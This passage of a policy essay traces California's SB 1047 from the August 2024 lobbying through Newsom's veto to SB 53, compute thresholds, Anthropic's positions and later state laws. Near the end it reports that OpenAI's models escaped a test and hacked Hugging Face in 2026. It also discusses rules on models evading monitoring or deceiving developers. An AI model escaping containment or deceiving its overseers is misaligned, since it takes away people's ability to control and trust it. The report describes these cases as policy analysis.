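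A coalition letter of 27 August shows why so few opponents changed their position. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that supporters had made several changes in good faith, but said these "cannot alter the bill's fundamental problem", which was that it regulated the development of models. Amendments could win over people who disliked particular clauses, but they did not address the objection that California should not regulate model development at all.

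The Senate approved the stricter version of the bill almost unanimously in May. After the amendments weakened it, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it by a smaller margin than before, 30 to 9. Both margins were still comfortable, and the main uncertainty was what Newsom would do.

### The supporters

The bill's best-known scientific supporters had backed it before the amendments. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on AI. Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist. They argued that the bill was light because it required no licence and let companies assess their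 own risks. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them.

A week later, legislators weakened the bill, which the professors had called the minimum. They kept the whistleblower protections, which the professors had specifically praised. Some other advocates thought the bill had lost too much. The journalist Kelsey Piper still considered it better than no law, but said the latest changes were bad for oversight of extremely powerful systems. The researcher David Manheim thought it was now unlikely to reduce the risk significantly.

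Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote on 26 August that SB 1047 was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. His support made it harder to portray the bill as the work of people hostile to technology. SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, also backed the bill.

Both sides claimed public support. The California Chamber of Commerce told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", then found 28 per cent in favour of the bill and 46 per cent against. Alexander reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in another poll, for which supporters and opponents had agreed on fair wording.

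On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent Newsom a letter supporting the bill. They included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic that May. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but some were publicly opposing their own employer's position. Those from Anthropic supported the bill more firmly than Amodei had.

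### The dispute over Anthropic's conduct

Many safety advocates welcomed Amodei's letter. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the bill for The Nation, thought the letter might determine whether the bill survived, because a leading developer had undermined the claim that it would be a disaster. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, praised Anthropic for explaining the bill's "importance, urgency, and feasibility". The bill's sponsors had said for months that companies could comply, but the claim was more convincing when it came from a company the bill would regulate.

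Alexander wrote that Anthropic "dithered" and then "come out in support" after legislators took its feedback into account. "Come out in support" is too generous, but he also noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, even though its opponents called it a plot by big AI companies to shut out smaller rivals.

Other advocates judged Anthropic by the amendments it had requested in July. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argued that limiting enforcement before harm occurred would remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes. It also criticised Anthropic's request on whistleblowers, which might have let companies stop employees from telling the Attorney General about an unreasonably dangerous model. It concluded that these were not the changes one would expect from a company worried about human extinction, though its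 author was unsure whether the original bill would do more good than harm.

The researcher Michael Cohen called it "jaw-dropping" that Anthropic had presented sceptical companies' freedom to skip precautions as an advantage. He said he would be "devastated" if Anthropic still opposed the bill after the amendments, because Anthropic's own caution would achieve nothing if its competitors were careless. When Lovely asked for the company's position at that point, a spokesperson said only that it was reviewing the new language.

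Before the August letter came out, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic in *AI #78* to support the bill publicly, and warned that if the company stayed neutral he would trust it less than if it had never got involved. He later called the letter excellent and mostly accurate, but wished for "a version of Anthropic where this letter was instead disappointing".

Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had recently joined TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted, since companies join such groups for many reasons and Anthropic's own letters took a different position. Still, its membership helped sustain an organisation that lobbied against a bill whose benefits Anthropic thought probably outweighed its costs.

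Opponents of the bill also attacked Anthropic. One called for a boycott of the company in a post that received more than 600,000 views, and accused it of being behind the bill. Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was, meaning keen to slow AI down. Brian Chau, another opponent, said this kind of hostility made him uncomfortable. Anthropic sells its models to startups, so it had a commercial reason to avoid a formal endorsement, though nothing shows that this was why Amodei withheld one.

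Jack Clark said SB 1047 raised questions with few obvious answers, such as how to balance precaution with experimentation and what role governments and auditors should have. He hoped the letter would help the wider debate. This explains why Anthropic was uncertain, but not why it declined to ask the governor to sign a bill it thought was probably worth having.

The complaint that Anthropic withheld support is stronger than the complaint that it weakened the bill. Wiener chose which amendments to accept, and he had reason to make concessions because Newsom might veto the bill. Anthropic alone decided whether to ask the governor to sign it.

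## The veto, and the laws that came after

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but that would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override, but it had won only 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where an override needed 54.

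### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected above all to defining the bill's scope by model size. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing, and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

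Newsom's complaints about size and use imply opposite changes to the bill. If small models are dangerous, the state should cover more models, but if large models mostly do harmless things, it should require less of the models it covers. A law could address both complaints by regulating uses instead of models, as laws on AI in hiring do. That works when the dangerous use is known in advance. But someone planning a biological attack with a chatbot is not using it in a setting that regulators have labelled high-risk, and the developer cannot tell beforehand which customer will try it. Newsom also overstated the burden on basic functions, since the bill's safeguards concerned only critical harm.

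Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom ignored most of what Anthropic and the legislature had negotiated over. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models without criticising it, and did not discuss audits, injunctions, whistleblowers or the deadline for reporting incidents. He wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for "bad actors", all of which SB 1047's supporters thought the bill provided. He also rejected the view, central to OpenAI's case against the bill, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

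Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the technology industry's power in the group's statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). She said that 80 per cent of voters nationally supported the bill, and that the public would now have to hope companies kept their voluntary commitments. She did not respond to Newsom's arguments about size and use.

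### How far Newsom and Amodei agreed

Newsom and Amodei both wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed, and both accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Both also looked to the federal AI Safety Institute for expertise.

Amodei and Newsom drew different conclusions from the same uncertainty. Amodei thought the state could legislate before anyone knew the best precautions, as long as the law relied on incentives, while Newsom wanted the evidence first. If Amodei's forecast of serious misuse within one to three years was right, waiting was risky, because the law that eventually replaced SB 1047 took effect more than 16 months after his letter.

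Anthropic and Newsom also disagreed about whether the bill should cover smaller companies and models. Amodei was reassured that it left out most smaller companies, and Anthropic had wanted it to cover fewer models over time. Newsom considered the exclusion of smaller models the bill's main defect.

Newsom did not mention Anthropic's letter, and nothing in his message shows that it influenced him. Earlier that month he had told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill this divisive, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". This remark suggests that lobbying mattered, but it doesn't indicate whose lobbying did.

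### Whether the size threshold would have worked

Later evidence supports Newsom's doubts about the threshold, though not quite for the reason he gave. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which put it below both of SB 1047's thresholds. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

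On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The operation counts include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models.

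SB 1047 initially covered only models above both thresholds, so it would not have applied to most of the Claude models released in 2026, whatever they cost to train. Anthropic could have released them without the testing, audits and incident reports that the bill required.

Kaplan attributed this mainly to better algorithms, which let a company get more out of the same computing power. His data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 after pretraining, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough because the tests used different settings.

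Newsom had worried about small, specialised models. The Claude models are general, but they became more capable with less computing than legislators expected. This would have created a similar problem for the bill, since a regulator watching only the largest training runs would have missed some of the most capable models.

The legislature had anticipated part of the problem by telling GovOps to update the computing threshold by January 2027. Kaplan published his figures four weeks before that deadline. GovOps might well have lowered the threshold in its first update, but it had no power to lower the $100 million minimum.

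As a rough estimate, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million pays for 50 million hours on one chip, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the computing threshold below that number would not have covered any more models, because models trained with less computing would have cost less than the bill's $100 million minimum. Cheaper chips would have made the problem worse, since $100 million would buy more operations. California would have needed a new law to cover a powerful model that cost $60 million.

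The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Kaplan proposed basing limits on a combination of measures, including a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. This is close to Newsom's suggestion that the state might evaluate a system's "actual risks". But a developer can run these tests only once a model exists, while SB 1047's first duties applied before training began. At that point, planned computing power is one of the few things anyone can measure. A size threshold still makes sense as a first filter, as long as a regulator can add models it misses.

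### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, whom Pelosi had cited in criticising SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

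The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they say, but it did not endorse any particular bill. It also found that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The group concluded that no single measure was adequate for setting thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes its advice that policymakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as the number it is set at.

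Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, a bill he already had before the legislature, and announced the change in July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. It sets no minimum cost for the model, but reserves its main duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the new name for an SSP. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more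 than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's computing threshold applies at least as strongly to SB 53, the law he signed. GovOps could have changed SB 1047's threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting by January 2027, and the legislature has to pass them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power in September 2025.

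They made many other cuts at the same time, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes these changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

### What Anthropic gained and gave up

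Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after those amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The bill now included several changes that Anthropic had requested in July 2024 and that Wiener had refused or only partly made in SB 1047.

| Subject | Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
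| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protect only reports about SSPs | Protected employees, and contractors and advisers working on the risks | Protects only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Remove | Kept | None |
| Open-ended category of harm | Remove | Kept | None |
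| Enforcement before harm | Only for missing, ignored or misleading plans, or imminent danger | Injunctions available for any violation | Penalties for missing, ignored or misleading plans, and for unreported incidents |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Developer shares liability if a poor SSP contributed | Reasonable care, judged partly by the SSP | No new liability |

SB 53's whistleblower protections were narrower than SB 1047's. In one respect, though, they were broader than Anthropic had asked for, because a protected employee can report a "specific and substantial" danger even if the company has broken no rule. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for protecting too few people.

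In August 2024, Amodei considered three features essential to any AI safety law: transparency, an incentive to make safety plans effective, and little collateral damage. SB 53 provides transparency, and it largely avoids collateral damage by limiting its main duties to a few rich companies. It does much less to create the incentive. The Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose, so a company can still publish a weak plan and follow it. Amodei had raised this objection to relying on transparency alone.

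SB 53's penalties are also small. For the developer in the earlier example, which spent $200 million on computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $20 million if its violation caused harm. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Victims of a catastrophe can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and a published framework might help them prove that a company had foreseen the risk. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not direct courts to consider the framework's quality.

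Anthropic had centred its 2024 case on liability, but did not include it among its suggested improvements to SB 53. It asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The second request was a notable change, because Amodei's longest complaint about SB 1047 had concerned an agency with that kind of power. Anthropic also called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might fall below it, as its own models soon did.

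Anthropic also described SB 1047 less favourably than before. It contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill because its precise tests would soon have been out of date. This criticism is fair for the July 2024 text, but much less so for the amended bill, which no longer required developers to specify their tests in detail before training.

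### Reporting and audits since SB 53

The first serious test of SB 53 exposed a gap in its reporting rules. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably explains why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody will usually meet none of these conditions.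 The Assembly committee's summary shows that the September amendments limited some categories to actual harm.

SB 1047 had a lower threshold for reporting, because an incident only had to raise the risk of critical harm, even if it hurt no one. The bill might have covered the Hugging Face hack if the models involved had been large enough. In this case, the definition of a reportable incident mattered more than whether companies had 72 hours or 15 days to report it, which Anthropic and Wiener had argued over.

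OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). In November 2026, Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in a press release titled *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*.

New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach, and all three states now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compares them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The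 Paypers, 2026).

Illinois has gone further on audits. SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have.

California still requires no such audits, so the "verify" half of the working group's approach remains underdeveloped. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argued that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the state is told about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who helped design the working group's approach, has since joined Anthropic, a company regulated under it.

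California has started by passing two laws that create a certification system for independent AI auditors, de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. These are probably SB 813 and AB 1405, which both dealt with independent oversight of AI. The state has until 1 January 2029 to get its auditor registry fully running, a year after the first audit requirements begin in Illinois.
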